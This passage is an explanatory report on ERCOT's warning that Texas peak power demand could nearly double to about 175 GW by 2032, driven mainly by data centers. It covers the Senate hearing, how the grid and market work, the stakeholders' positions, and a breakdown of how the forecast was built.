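# ERCOT's warning that Texas power demand could double by 2032

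## The Texas grid and the July 2026 warning

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the power grid and wholesale power market that serve most of Texas. On 29 July 2026, its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told a state Senate committee that demand on the grid could reach about 175,000 megawatts (MW) by 2032. That is nearly double the record of 91,308 MW, set during a heat wave a week earlier. Vegas named data centers as the main cause. He also warned that shortages would become more frequent if nearly all new supply kept coming from solar, wind and batteries.

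A megawatt is enough power for roughly 250 Texas homes during the hours of heaviest use. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, so the forecast is 175 GW, compared with a record of 91 GW.

### The hearing

The Senate Committee on Business and Commerce, chaired by Senator Charles Schwertner, had two subjects that day. The Texas Senate's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) lists the state of the grid first. Under that heading, the committee was to examine the rules for Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), a 2025 law on connecting very large power users, confidence in ERCOT's forecasts, and the reforms that followed Winter Storm Uri, which left millions of Texans without power in February 2021. It was also to consider whether the state needed further changes "to support a robust energy-only market".

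The Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2026) runs to eight pages, largely of landowners and local officials. Most of the witnesses came to speak about the hearing's other subject, a plan to run 765-kilovolt transmission lines across private land. Those listed for the grid include Google, Amazon Web Services, the data-center company Compass, power generators, industrial users, the Sierra Club and the market's independent monitor.

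Vegas attributed the growth to data centers, a rising population and new industry, according to *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026) in The Texas Tribune. *Texas power demand could double with data center surge* (Webb, 2026) reports that large projects, almost all of them data centers, would add at least 65 GW. That is more than three quarters of the roughly 84 GW increase from the July record. The 175 GW figure came from spoken testimony. Vegas's slides, *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), instead cover the customers and power plants that have asked to connect. ERCOT's April forecast for 2032 was far higher, at 367.79 GW, and regulators thought it was almost certainly flawed.

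Vegas had given the committee a similar warning in June 2024, when he said Texas might need nearly twice as much power within six years (The Texas Tribune, 2024). That forecast was also based partly on requests from data centers and other large users that had not yet signed final agreements.

Thomas Gleeson chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), the state regulator that oversees ERCOT. He told the senators that Texas was also growing well beyond data centers, and that serving everyone else would require "a balanced mix of resources". He said of the week of records that "we had no issue hitting that peak". The Texas Tribune described the regulators as confident that the grid would meet the coming demand, though they wanted more gas-fired plants for the hours after sunset.

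Some senators wanted to go further. Phil King, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked whether Texas should require half, or some other share, of new generation to be dispatchable, according to Inside Climate News' *As Solar and Batteries Dominate in Texas, Republican Lawmakers Consider Natural Gas*. Dispatchable plants are those that operators can turn up on request, and in Texas they mostly burn gas. Vegas replied that a quota would be "a pretty significant policy change", but he and Gleeson both saw a need for long-term incentives to build gas plants. Senator Lois Kolkhorst, also a Republican, blamed federal tax credits for the lead that renewables had gained and said that "sometimes distortion deserves distortion". Katie Coleman defended the market as it stands against measures to favor gas. She spoke for oil and gas, chemical and manufacturing trade groups, which represented the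 largest power buyers in the room, including some that produce gas.

### What ERCOT and the PUC do

ERCOT balances electricity supply and demand moment to moment, runs the market where generators sell their power, and plans the high-voltage network, but it owns no power plants or wires. In its slides on the new transmission lines, ERCOT (2026) described itself as the only planning coordinator for the Texas Interconnection, the separate network that serves most of the state. Vegas (2025), in *Testimony of Mr. Pablo Vegas*, told a US House subcommittee that ERCOT manages the flow of power to more than 27 million people. ERCOT handles about 90% of the state's electricity demand, according to an estimate in *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*, an analysis by IEEFA, a research group that favors a shift away from fossil fuels.

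The PUC writes the rules that ERCOT works under, decides applications for new transmission lines and supervises utilities. At an ordinary meeting the day after the hearing, the commissioners asked for public comment on a plan to pay large users to cut demand in emergencies, according to *Texas Political Spotlight* (2026), a newsletter from USLege, a company that tracks legislatures. They also approved a utility's plan to make its system more resilient and sent back a transmission line application because it lacked cost comparisons.

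Private companies, along with some city utilities and cooperatives, decide how many power plants Texas will have, and neither body makes that decision for them. The Legislature can change the terms under which they build, and its next regular session starts in January 2027, which is why a midsummer hearing drew so many lobbyists.

### Power, energy and balance

Power is the rate at which a plant makes electricity or a customer uses it. Energy is the total over time, so one gigawatt (GW) sustained for one hour is one gigawatt-hour (GWh). Generators on the grid produced 51,550 GWh in July 2026, according to ERCOT's monthly overview (2026). That is an average of 69 GW over the month's 744 hours, but peak demand, the highest level reached, was above 91 GW. The grid needs enough working capacity to cover that peak, even if some of it sits idle for most of the year.

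The distinction between power and energy matters for batteries, which have limits on both. The battery projects seeking connection at the end of July totaled 166 GW of power and an estimated 398 GWh of energy, so the average battery could run at full output for about 2.4 hours before it was empty.

Supply has to match demand at every moment because the wires store no power. When customers draw more power than plants are feeding in, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 cycles per second. A slight dip does no harm because plants and batteries that ERCOT holds in reserve raise their output within seconds, but a deep dip can cause generators to disconnect to protect themselves, which widens the gap and may cause more of them to disconnect. ERCOT currently controls frequency very well. On the standard measure, where a grid must stay above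 100%, it averaged 183% over the twelve months to July 2026.

Most American grids can import power from their neighbors during a shortage, but Texas can import only a little. Its grid is not synchronized with the two large ones that cover the rest of the country, so power can cross only through special converter stations, which carry a small fraction of the state's peak demand. The separation is old and largely deliberate, because Texas utilities kept their lines inside the state to avoid federal regulation of interstate power sales. Texas therefore has to resolve almost all of any shortage itself, with its plants generating more or its customers using less.

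### A market that pays for energy

ERCOT has an "energy-only" market, in which power plants earn money mainly from the electricity they deliver. In many other parts of the United States, plants are also paid for being available, whether or not anyone needs them that day. Generators in ERCOT offer their output at a price, and ERCOT takes the cheapest offers first. Solar and wind farms have no fuel to buy, so they generally run whenever they can. Gas plants come next, Vegas told the senators, and then the state's 15 coal plants. ERCOT also pays for reserves that stand ready to help in the next few minutes or hours, but these payments are small at present. The reserve services it bought a day ahead cost $9.85 million in all of July 2026.

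In this system, high prices are supposed to prompt investors to build power plants, since nobody orders their construction. When supply runs short, the wholesale price can climb as high as $5,000 per megawatt-hour, and a plant can earn a large part of its yearly income in a few such hours. Investors will build only if they expect more hours like that.

Price spikes have recently been rare. Between June and September 2023, the peak day-ahead price went above $1,000 per megawatt-hour on 20 days, by IEEFA's count. Over the same months of 2026, it never exceeded $229, even though demand was higher. Customers benefited, but Bill Barnes of NRG Energy, a company that owns gas plants, told the committee that for anyone considering investing in one, such prices are "a retirement signal". He said the market looks oversupplied now but could look very different in three years, once more large users have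 connected. Barnes has an interest in higher payments to gas plants, but the difficulty he described is real, because a gas plant takes years to build and today's prices are a poor guide to future demand.

ERCOT has one power of command over existing plants, which is to order them to start up when the market has not brought them on. In July 2026 it used that power on 22 units for 422 operating hours, 89% of them to ensure enough capacity. Operators therefore did not rely on prices alone, even in a comfortable month.

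### From conservation calls to ordered outages

When ERCOT expects power supply to be tight, it starts with public notices and escalates from there. *Heavy Load* (Shultson, 2023), written for readers of a Hill Country newspaper, describes the order as voluntary conservation notices, then appeals, then emergency operations. The sequence below adds the earlier and later stages.

1. ERCOT issues a Weather Watch when it forecasts high demand and possibly lower reserves. It expects normal conditions, so nobody needs to do anything, as one such notice in the Taylor Press' *ERCOT issues weather watch* explained.
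2. A voluntary conservation notice asks homes and businesses to use less if they safely can.
3. A conservation appeal makes the same request with more urgency, because ERCOT now expects reserves to run low.
4. If reserves keep falling, ERCOT declares an energy emergency, which has three levels. At the first it draws on whatever supply remains, including imports. At the second it calls on customers who have agreed in advance to cut their use. Only at the third does it order utilities to disconnect customers, normally in rotation so that no area stays dark for long.

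In an ordered outage, operators cut power to some customers to keep the grid's frequency from falling far enough to shut down the whole network. During Winter Storm Uri, so much generation had failed that utilities in many places could not rotate the outages, and some households went without power for days. The Legislature has since required plants to prepare for extreme weather, and SB 6 set rules for cutting off data centers during emergencies.

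ERCOT used none of these measures on the record days of July 2026. It issued two notices that month, one about a geomagnetic storm and one because a scheduling process had not finished on time. When demand reached its record, the grid had more than 20 GW of committed capacity to spare.

### What Vegas said, and what he left open

Vegas said that if the recent pattern of new supply "continues while load grows very rapidly", Texas would see "a lot more scarcity events". ("Load" is the industry's word for demand.) He said he would not expect the July peaks to stay as easy to meet. In two to three years, he said, "I think it will be much more difficult". That means the difficulties would start around 2028 or 2029, well before demand could double.

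He did not predict a blackout. In power markets, "scarcity" usually refers to hours when reserves are thin and prices jump, and most such hours pass without anyone losing power. Webb described the risk more strongly, as a possibility of more grid emergencies, but an emergency can also end before it reaches the level at which outages begin. Press reports also differed on how firm the forecast was. Cobler wrote that demand "will be" nearly double the record, while Webb wrote "could reach". "Could" is safer because ERCOT is still rebuilding its forecasting method.

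ABC13 Houston's *Texas power leaders warn more demand is coming* (2026) quoted Vegas's testimony that the mix "we're seeing today" was "well over 90 percent" renewables and battery storage. The station introduced the remark by saying that most of the state's power generation already comes from renewables. The figure is wrong as a description of the power Texans now use. Gas supplied 48% of the power and solar 32% during the hour of record demand, according to Mey (2026), in *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record*, a note from the US Energy Information Administration. The figure also doesn't match the list of projects waiting to connect, of which solar, wind and batteries make up about 82%.

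Inside Climate News reported the same remark as referring to the resources that "have come onto the grid", meaning recent additions. This fits the rest of the testimony. Vegas said ERCOT had added 16,000 MW of generation in the previous year, most of it solar and batteries, and "if that continues" makes sense only if it refers to something still under way. He was concerned about what companies are choosing to build, which can change during the forecast period.

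### The record, before and since

Peak demand in Texas used to climb slowly. The figures below up to 2023 are selected from ERCOT's list of records (2025), and those for 2026 come from The Texas Tribune's account of the hearing.

| Date | Peak demand (MW) |
|---|---|
| August 2000 | 57,606 |
| August 2011 | 68,379 |
| August 2019 | 74,820 |
| 20 July 2022 | 80,148 |
| 10 August 2023 | 85,508 |
| 21 July 2026 | 87,403 |
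| 22 July 2026 | 91,308 |

Other sources give slightly different numbers for 22 July. ERCOT's preliminary hourly value is 91,134 MW, and IEEFA gives 91,089 MW. The higher figure is probably a reading over a shorter interval, since an hourly average is lower than the highest moment within that hour. The differences are too small to affect the comparison with 2032.

In mid-August, ERCOT predicted that demand would beat the July record on each of the five days from 20 to 24 August, Rosenthal and Hast (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags*. The weather stayed very hot, and average demand over the week to 22 August reached a record 74.5 GW, according to Mey (2026) in *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high*. But the hourly record set on 22 July still stood in September, according to DiGangi (2026) in *ERCOT load continues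 to reach record highs*, and on 2 November, according to IEEFA.

Since December 2025, ERCOT has excluded the power that batteries draw while charging from its public demand figures. *Another Record Bites the Dust*, an analysis by the grid data company Grid Status, found that with charging included, demand was higher on 30 July than on 22 July. Battery operators used to have little reason to charge at the peak because power was expensive then, but in the summer of 2026 it was often cheap enough to be worth buying.

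ERCOT's peak demand record rose by about 28 GW between 2000 and 2023. To reach 175 GW by 2032, it would have to rise by three times as much in six years.

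## What the parties to the dispute hold

None of the main parties denies that Texas will use much more power in 2032 than it does now. They disagree about how much more, and about what the state should do first. ERCOT and the PUC want companies to build more gas-fired plants. Some market analysts doubt that demand can grow as fast as forecast. Environmental groups would rely on solar, batteries and lower consumption. Governor Greg Abbott, other politicians and many rural residents want data centers to meet conditions before more of them connect to the grid. Developers have replied mostly to Abbott.

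### ERCOT and the PUC: more plants that can run at night

Vegas and Gleeson assume that the growth is real. In June 2026 ERCOT was tracking about 474 GW of requests from large loads, meaning single customers that usually need 75 MW or more. Officials don't expect most of that to be built. They consider about 65 GW the most likely to appear by 2032, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*.

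The two officials also argue that supply is now tightest in late evening, when the sun has set and the batteries are running out, because solar farms carry the grid through hot afternoons. Gas plants supply most of the state's power at those hours, The Texas Tribune reported. But companies have been adding mostly solar and batteries, and the projects waiting to connect are a similar mix. Data centers need power day and night. The officials conclude that if many of them arrive and the mix of new supply stays the same, power will run short more often in the evening. They therefore want long-term incentives to build dispatchable plants.

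The same officials credited solar and batteries with getting the grid through July easily, and they expect both to meet much of the coming demand.

Owners of gas plants also favor a better demand forecast. Walt Baum, who heads Powering Texans, a trade association for gas generators, told the senators that it would encourage companies to build, because "we're going to know these projects are real". He also raised the possibility of changing how ERCOT prices power from dispatchable plants, which could benefit his members.

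### The forecast skeptics: demand cannot outrun supply

ERCOT has produced two very different figures for demand in 2032, and critics of one don't necessarily dispute the other. Eli Rubin, an analyst at EBW Analytics Group, rejected the preliminary forecast of 368 GW that ERCOT filed in April. Rigzone's *ERCOT Sees Demand More Than Quadrupling Current Peak* quoted him as writing that it "will almost certainly not happen". The forecast had demand reaching 278 GW as early as 2029, and Rubin called a tripling within three years "all but physically impossible".

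ERCOT largely agreed with him. In its release, it described the forecast as a snapshot rather than a prediction of what companies would build, and Vegas said he believed the number was too high. Rubin's remark came three months before Vegas mentioned 175 GW, so it isn't evidence against that figure. Rubin also expected demand to grow, and he cited forecasts of up to 98 GW for the summer of 2026, though the actual peak was almost 7 GW lower.

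Ascend Analytics, which sells forecasts to power companies and investors, doubts growth on the scale of 175 GW. It expects a peak of about 120 GW in 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*). ERCOT's adjusted forecast for that year was 138 GW, and the utilities that own the power lines had reported 208 GW.

Ascend Analytics' *Can ERCOT's Energy Supply Keep Pace with Soaring Demand Appetite?* calls the appetite for power "functionally infinite" but argues that a data center cannot start up until there is generation to serve it. "If it can't get met, it's not coming online," said Brent Nelson, who runs Ascend's market research. Gas turbines are scarce, power plants take years to develop, and connecting them to the grid is slow, so Ascend thinks developers can realistically add only about 40 GW of new generation by 2030.

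The estimate also assumes delays and a success rate of 55.4% for proposed loads. That rate can't apply to the whole 474 GW queue, since the result would be more than 260 GW, so it presumably covers a narrower group of projects.

Ascend's figure is for 2030 and Vegas's is for 2032, so both could be correct. But peak demand would then have to grow by about 7 GW a year until 2030 and by more than 27 GW a year for the next two years. Nothing in Ascend's account of turbines and grid connections suggests such a jump.

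Ascend's lower forecast gives little reason to expect a more reliable grid. If data centers are waiting to use whatever new supply arrives, the grid would be as tight at 120 GW as at 175 GW, and Ascend does expect more frequent scarcity. If most requests were instead speculative and the companies behind them gave up, Texas might have spare power and transmission lines built for customers who never came.

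The skeptics can also point to ERCOT's February 2025 warning that, in its worst scenario, demand could exceed supply from the summer of 2026. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that some experts called the assumptions flawed and too pessimistic. The summer of 2026 passed without a shortage, but ERCOT had also published milder scenarios in which supply stayed just ahead of demand.

Ramanan Krishnamoorti, the University of Houston's vice president for energy and innovation, expects more growth than any of these analysts. He told ABC13 Houston that a doubling was "exactly what we've been predicting" and that demand could as much as quadruple in the next ten years. Four times the July record is about 365 GW, which is almost the same as the April forecast, but demand would reach it around 2036 instead of 2032, so he and Rubin could both be right. The station's report includes no calculation for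 his estimate.

### Clean-energy advocates: solar, batteries and less waste

Cyrus Reed, conservation director of the Lone Star Chapter, the Texas branch of the environmental group Sierra Club, told a state House committee in August that renewable energy was a solution for the grid, not a problem (Reed 2026, *Comments of the Lone Star Chapter of the Sierra Club*). He said that renewables provided about 35% of the state's electricity in 2025, and more than half on many days, without using water or creating emissions. He added that batteries often steady the grid on summer evenings and early winter mornings, which are among the hours that worry regulators.

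Reed's other main premise is that Texas has barely tried to reduce demand. Private utilities in the state must run energy-saving programs, but their goals amount to about 0.2% of load, according to Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1*. The chapter wants to raise that to 1% by 2030. It also sees room for more rooftop solar, home batteries and "demand response", in which customers are paid to use less power at busy times. ERCOT already pays large users for such cuts, and Reed wants a similar service for homes. The chapter cites reports that investment in saving energy and shifting when it is used could free thousands or even tens of thousands of megawatts. The highest estimates could replace many power plants, though a few thousand megawatts would offset only a small part of 84 GW of growth.

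He also expects less demand than ERCOT's spring forecast implied. He supposed a figure of 110 or 120 GW for 2032 to argue that even growth to that level could affect reliability, bills, water and air quality.

The Sierra Club chapter argues in its *2027 Legislative Policy Platform* (2026) that Texas should keep building solar and batteries, use less energy, and avoid paying companies to build gas or nuclear plants. It says billions in subsidies for those plants would raise costs and lock in pollution.

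The chapter accepts some measures that back up renewables. Reed's list of improvements since Winter Storm Uri includes a new requirement for future renewable projects to firm up their output in riskier hours and a planned reserve service for dispatchable power, though he wants batteries to qualify for that service.

On data centers, Reed is closer to the politicians who want to slow them down. The chapter backed SB 6 and ERCOT's new method of studying requests in groups, but he called a pause on new connections "imperative" while the Legislature writes stronger protections. He wanted Abbott to call a special session in September 2026 rather than wait until January.

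### Abbott and his critics: conditions first

Abbott, a Republican, spent 2025 courting large data-center projects and called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development, but had changed his emphasis by the following summer. In June 2026 he ordered the PUC to make data centers fully fund the electric infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). In July he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods, where residents feared for their water supplies and communities. The developer of a proposed site in Henderson County then dropped its plans to acquire land, according to The Daily Signal's *Abbott Orders Audit of Texas Data Centers, Pausing Future Grid Connections* (2026). On 3 August Abbott told the PUC and ERCOT to approve no more data centers until they had audited every project seeking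 a connection.

Governor Abbott argued that connection requests totaling more than five times the record peak could endanger the grid (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). He also argued that the state could not make informed decisions about the projects because some data centers had failed to complete a PUC survey of their water and power use (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). Fewer than 30% responded to that survey, which Webb described as voluntary, and only 17% answered another agency's mandatory survey on water. Abbott therefore wants developers to disclose who owns each project, how much power and water it will need, how much of each it will supply itself, what tax breaks it gets, and how it will protect its neighbors. He wants the state to refuse to connect any project that does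 not comply.

Some of Abbott's critics think his response is too weak. Gina Hinojosa, his Democratic opponent in the November 2026 election, called for a moratorium until the Legislature met and said that Abbott's pause "could be for one day". Adrian Shelley, Texas director of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the audit "another Band-Aid". Luke Metzger of Environment Texas was more positive, saying that the state was asking the right questions but had to turn the answers into safeguards.

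Two days after the hearing, two other Republicans, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and Senator Schwertner, asked the PUC to reject applications for $33 billion of extra-high-voltage lines. The lines could supply data centers and the oil and gas industry.

A poll taken shortly before Abbott's order put him only one point ahead of Hinojosa. Landon Lill, an energy lawyer at Baker Botts, said the "cynical view" was that politicians wanted to slow things slightly to get re-elected. An electoral motive would not make Abbott's argument wrong, but the possibility of one makes it harder to know how long the conditions will last.

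The PUC and ERCOT have asked lawmakers to make data centers register with the state, to clarify the agencies' power to set reliability requirements, and to extend a law against foreign threats to infrastructure to cover large data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*. Gleeson wrote to Abbott in July about the agencies' work, but most of the policies he described had already begun under the 2025 law, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

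### The developers' reply

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, did not oppose the audit. He said it could "showcase the good actors" if officials did it properly, and he urged them to move swiftly.

Speed matters because projects in ERCOT's first combined study of large loads, known as Batch Zero, could get most of the power available from 2028 to 2032. The study will set how much each project may draw in each of those years. Later applicants may have to wait years for new transmission lines. ERCOT postponed the study because of Abbott's order.

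Developers must keep their land and financing in place during the audit. Seyfarth's *Texas Pauses Pending Data Center Grid Interconnections for Project-by-Project Audit* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, identifies timing as the immediate business problem. Another law firm, Troutman, warned of a delay of unknown length. Lill said that smaller developers could not afford to hold their financing that long. One of his clients had already asked whether it was too late to withdraw and recover its fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW site.

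The industry also argues that serious projects have already proved themselves. Arushi Sharma Frank, an investor at Luminary Strategies, said that the larger projects that qualified for Batch Zero were well financed and might be able to ride out the pause. The entry rules partly support her. A new project had to post the $50,000 per megawatt and have a qualifying study and a computer model of how its equipment would behave on the grid. By late July, ERCOT had excluded 47 projects that had not supplied the model, according to Vegas's slides. It also planned to ask a sample of developers for documents such as equipment orders, land agreements and contracts with the companies that would use the site.

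Abbott's audit, however, covers every project instead of a sample, and it covers water, tax breaks and effects on neighbors as well as whether a project is real. A developer could pass all of ERCOT's tests without having any evidence to offer a county worried about its wells.

Skybox, a data-center developer, and Mara, a bitcoin miner that also builds data centers, are among the companies that committed to Abbott's standards, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026). Frank also wanted the special session that Reed wanted, because as an investor she would rather know the new rules early.

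### Five disputed questions

The parties divide on five questions:

1. How much of the new demand will appear, and by when? Vegas says about 175 GW in total by 2032. Ascend's reasoning points to much less, and Krishnamoorti thinks the growth could go much further after that.
2. Which hours could run short? Regulators worry most about late evening. The advocates answer that batteries already help then, so the dispute turns on how long a shortage might last.
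3. What should fill those hours? ERCOT, the PUC and the generators want more gas plants, while the Sierra Club wants more storage and lower demand.
4. Can data centers cut their use when the grid is short? The PUC and ERCOT plan to require new ones to do so quickly on instruction. If that works, Texas needs fewer plants for its worst hours.
5. Who pays? Abbott and Reed both say that data centers should cover their own costs. Krishnamoorti expects ordinary customers to bear some of them anyway.

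Many of these positions are compatible. Vegas and Ascend disagree about the size of the growth, but both expect more scarcity. Ed Hirs, an energy economist at the University of Houston, told KTTZ (2026) that the Texas economy would be "dead in the water" without wind, solar and batteries, but he also considers gas, coal and nuclear plants necessary. Conditions on data centers are consistent with any of the forecasts, although strict conditions would reduce the demand that arrives by 2032.

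The sharpest conflict over supply is about public support for gas plants, which many Republican senators want and the Sierra Club opposes. Abbott and Reed agree on a pause but disagree about data centers that generate their own power. Abbott is using an audit to find out how much of its own power each project will generate. Reed fears that requiring data centers to generate their own power would produce hundreds of small gas or diesel plants, many of them dirty and cut off from the grid. Ascend objects that such a rule would remove the scarcity that owners of existing plants are counting on for income.

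## How the 2032 forecast reached 175 gigawatts

Vegas's slides did not show how ERCOT reached 175 GW, but two figures ERCOT had published add up to 176 GW. In April it forecast that ordinary customers and the large loads already running would together need 111 GW in 2032. In July it counted 65 GW of requests from the large loads that had gone furthest in Batch Zero. ERCOT has not confirmed that it added these figures, but six weeks before the hearing the PUC had told it to build the forecast on those same large loads.

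### Forecasting ordinary demand

ERCOT forecasts ordinary demand from the weather and the economy. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) describes a method with four main steps:

1. ERCOT divides its territory into eight weather zones. In each, it projects the number of homes, businesses and industrial sites from data on housing, population and employment.
2. It fits statistical models that relate each zone's hourly demand to the number of customers, the temperature, the hour, the day of the week and the month. It builds them on 60% of the data from January 2019 to May 2024, uses another 30% to pick the most accurate, and tests those on the last 10%.
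3. It runs the weather of each year from 2008 to 2024 through the models for every future year. This gives 17 possible summer peaks, and their average is the forecast for normal weather.
4. It adds electric-vehicle charging and existing cryptocurrency mines, then subtracts the output of rooftop solar panels.

These sources grow slowly. Lamb and Morris (2025), in *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025*, projected that economic growth would raise demand by 1.1% to 1.3% a year through 2031. Electric vehicles would draw up to 2.6 GW by then, and rooftop solar would reduce the summer peak by about 2.4 GW. ERCOT assumed that crypto mines, which already had about 3.7 GW on the grid, would halve their use during summer peak hours, as they had before.

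The weather assumed can change the forecast peak by several gigawatts. For 2025, the models gave a peak of 78.6 GW with 2021's weather and 85.0 GW with 2011's. ERCOT also assumed that homes and appliances would become no more efficient than they were in the years it studied. If they do, the forecast would be too high.

The headline figures are for summer, and a severe winter storm could push demand higher. Lamb and Morris estimated that a repeat of February 2021's weather would bring a peak of 160.6 GW in 2031, 16 GW above the summer peak in the same forecast.

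### Adding the large loads

Statistical models cannot predict unbuilt data centers, so ERCOT relies on the utilities that own the power lines to report what customers have requested. Before 2024, it counted only projects with signed contracts. House Bill 5066, a 2023 law, then required ERCOT to accept projects without a contract if an officer of the utility vouched for them in a letter. Lamb and Morris noted that ERCOT had little data to check those letters against.

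In ERCOT's 2025 figures, taking the officers' letters at face value raised the 2031 peak from 119 GW with contracts alone to 218 GW. Counting every inquiry that utilities had received would have brought it to 340 GW.

ERCOT considered 218 GW too high and produced its own adjusted forecast of 145 GW, using the record of recent projects:

- It delayed every new large load by 180 days, the average delay among projects due to start between 2022 and 2024.
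- It cut data centers to 49.8% of the power they had requested, because those that started in the same years had drawn that much on average at their highest.
- It cut projects backed only by an officer's letter to 55.4%, the share of such projects due in 2024 that had started.

A 1,000 MW data center backed only by a letter therefore counted as 276 MW. Ascend's success rate of 55.4% is the same as ERCOT's. It covers only one year of projects, and ERCOT counted a project as a success once it had started, however little power it was using. The 49.8% could instead be too low, because a data center that opened in 2024 may still have been filling with servers.

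### The 368 GW forecast

In 2026 ERCOT had to start again from the utilities' numbers. SB 6 directed it to include their data on large loads, Utility Dive reported, and under the PUC's forecasting rule it needed the commission's approval for any adjustment. The utilities also reported medium loads (25 to 75 MW). In April, Vegas (2026) gave ERCOT's board the results in *CEO Update*. The table rounds them to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, and the middle column is the difference between his two totals.

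| Year | Ordinary demand and large loads already running (GW) | New medium and large loads reported by utilities (GW) | Forecast peak (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 98.1 | 14.3 | 112.4 |
| 2027 | 100.9 | 52.0 | 152.9 |
| 2028 | 102.4 | 119.0 | 221.4 |
| 2029 | 105.4 | 172.6 | 278.0 |
| 2030 | 107.3 | 212.4 | 319.7 |
| 2031 | 108.0 | 238.7 | 346.7 |
| 2032 | 111.3 | 256.5 | 367.8 |

Data centers other than crypto mines made up 228 GW of the 243 GW that utilities reported from large loads for 2032.

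ERCOT could see that the forecast was too high even for its first year. It showed a peak of 112 GW in 2026, but Utility Dive reported that ERCOT expected between 90.5 and 98 GW that summer. The actual peak was 91.3 GW. The forecast for 2027 was just as implausible. It showed almost 40 GW of data centers in operation, but in its April newsletter, ERCOT (2026) counted only 5.9 GW of demand from large loads of every kind.

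ERCOT had designed its system for handling requests around a queue of 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025, according to *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (Cobler, 2026). To join the queue, a company only had to fill out an information form. Matthew Boms, who heads the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, told Cobler that speculators had joined without doing the work needed to finance and build a data center.

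Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the PUC that ERCOT had concerns about using the figures to study transmission or whether supply would be adequate. Planning for 368 GW could lead Texas to build unnecessary transmission lines.

### Two ways to correct it

On 18 May ERCOT offered the PUC two possible corrections in its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). The first was to scale down the utilities' figures using a historical success rate. ERCOT would take the data centers and similar projects that utilities had reported in 2025 as due to start by 1 March 2026, and calculate the share that had started. The second was to replace the utilities' figures for large loads with those from Batch Zero.

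ERCOT preferred Batch Zero, arguing that the study would produce a transmission plan utilities could carry out and that the industry had examined its entry criteria more closely than those behind the April forecast. The PUC's staff agreed. On 18 June the commissioners told ERCOT to count only Batch Zero Base Load, the projects that Batch Zero can treat as given because of their earlier studies. ERCOT (2026) summarized the commissioners' reasoning in its June newsletter, writing that the batch process had been through extensive public comment and that using it would base planning on "actual numbers". The PUC also let ERCOT skip that year's regional transmission plan and its May report on supply and demand, both of which depended on the forecast.

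These are good reasons for planners to use the same list of projects in every study, but weaker evidence that the projects will use all the power they have requested. A developer can have land, equipment and a contract and still use half the power it requested, as the earlier data centers did. The success-rate method is at least based on what projects have done, although its record is short and comes from a period when data centers were smaller and fewer.

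ERCOT's notice included neither the success rate nor the resulting 2032 peak. Based on the April figures, every ten percentage points in the success rate adds about 26 GW to the peak. To reach 175 GW, ERCOT would have to assume that a quarter of the reported new load appears. Applying last year's factors for data centers to all of that load would give a peak of about 182 GW if every project had only an officer's letter, and 239 GW if every project had a contract. A six-month delay would lower either result by 2 to 4 GW.

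The Base Load method also has a wide range. By 28 July, ERCOT had found 150 projects, requesting 65 GW, eligible as Base Load. It had not yet classified another 25 GW, and 114 GW more was eligible for Batch Zero only as studied load, which may receive only part of the power requested. The total of about 205 GW was twice the "roughly 100+ GW" that ERCOT had expected in June to qualify in all.

The table below adds different amounts of new large load to the April forecast of 111.3 GW for ordinary demand. Except in the last row, the totals are simple sums, not ERCOT forecasts.

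| New load counted | Peak in 2032 (GW) |
|---|---|
| None | 111 |
| Base Load at half of its requested power | 144 |
| A quarter of everything utilities reported | 175 |
| Base Load in full | 176 |
| Half of everything utilities reported | 240 |
| Base Load, undecided projects and all studied load | 315 |
| Everything utilities reported | 368 |

*July 2026 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026) reports an ERCOT proposal to test the grid's reliability against "bookend" scenarios, which add studied load to the Batch Zero forecast. Testing against these scenarios would be more informative than using a single peak, because most of the uncertainty is in the large loads.

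### Does the 65 GW include load already running?

Batch Zero probably includes some large loads that are already running. Such loads can enter without submitting a new computer model, according to Vegas's July slides, and Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process* describes Base Load as including projects that are "already energized". ERCOT's April figure for ordinary demand also includes large loads in operation, so adding it to the Batch Zero figure would count some of them twice.

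The overlap is small compared with the total. If both figures include all 5.9 GW of the demand that ERCOT observed in April, removing the duplicate lowers the 2032 peak from 176 to about 170 GW. Another 3.2 GW had approval to start but was not operating. If ERCOT also counted that twice, the peak would be 167 GW. ERCOT may have already removed the duplicates before Vegas spoke.

The overlap also reduces data centers' share of the growth. With 5.9 GW already running, about 59 GW of the 65 GW would be new, or 70% of the total increase instead of 77%.

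A second correction lowered the starting point. The April forecast put ordinary demand in 2026 at 98.1 GW, almost 7 GW above the record set in July, which already included the large loads then in operation. Hanson and colleagues reported in July that ERCOT had since matched the 2026 value to the middle of its short-term outlook. The lower figure accounts for large customers cutting their use during the four summer peaks that set their transmission charges. Without those cuts, ERCOT expected peaks to be 3.1 to 3.3 GW higher in each year to 2031.

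If ordinary demand starts at 91.3 GW and grows by the 13.2 GW in the April forecast, it reaches 104.5 GW in 2032. Adding 59 GW of new large loads brings the total to about 164 GW, still 79% above the record, so neither correction removes the problem Vegas described. The total depends much more on whether Base Load projects use their full requests than on either correction.

### How fast demand would have to grow

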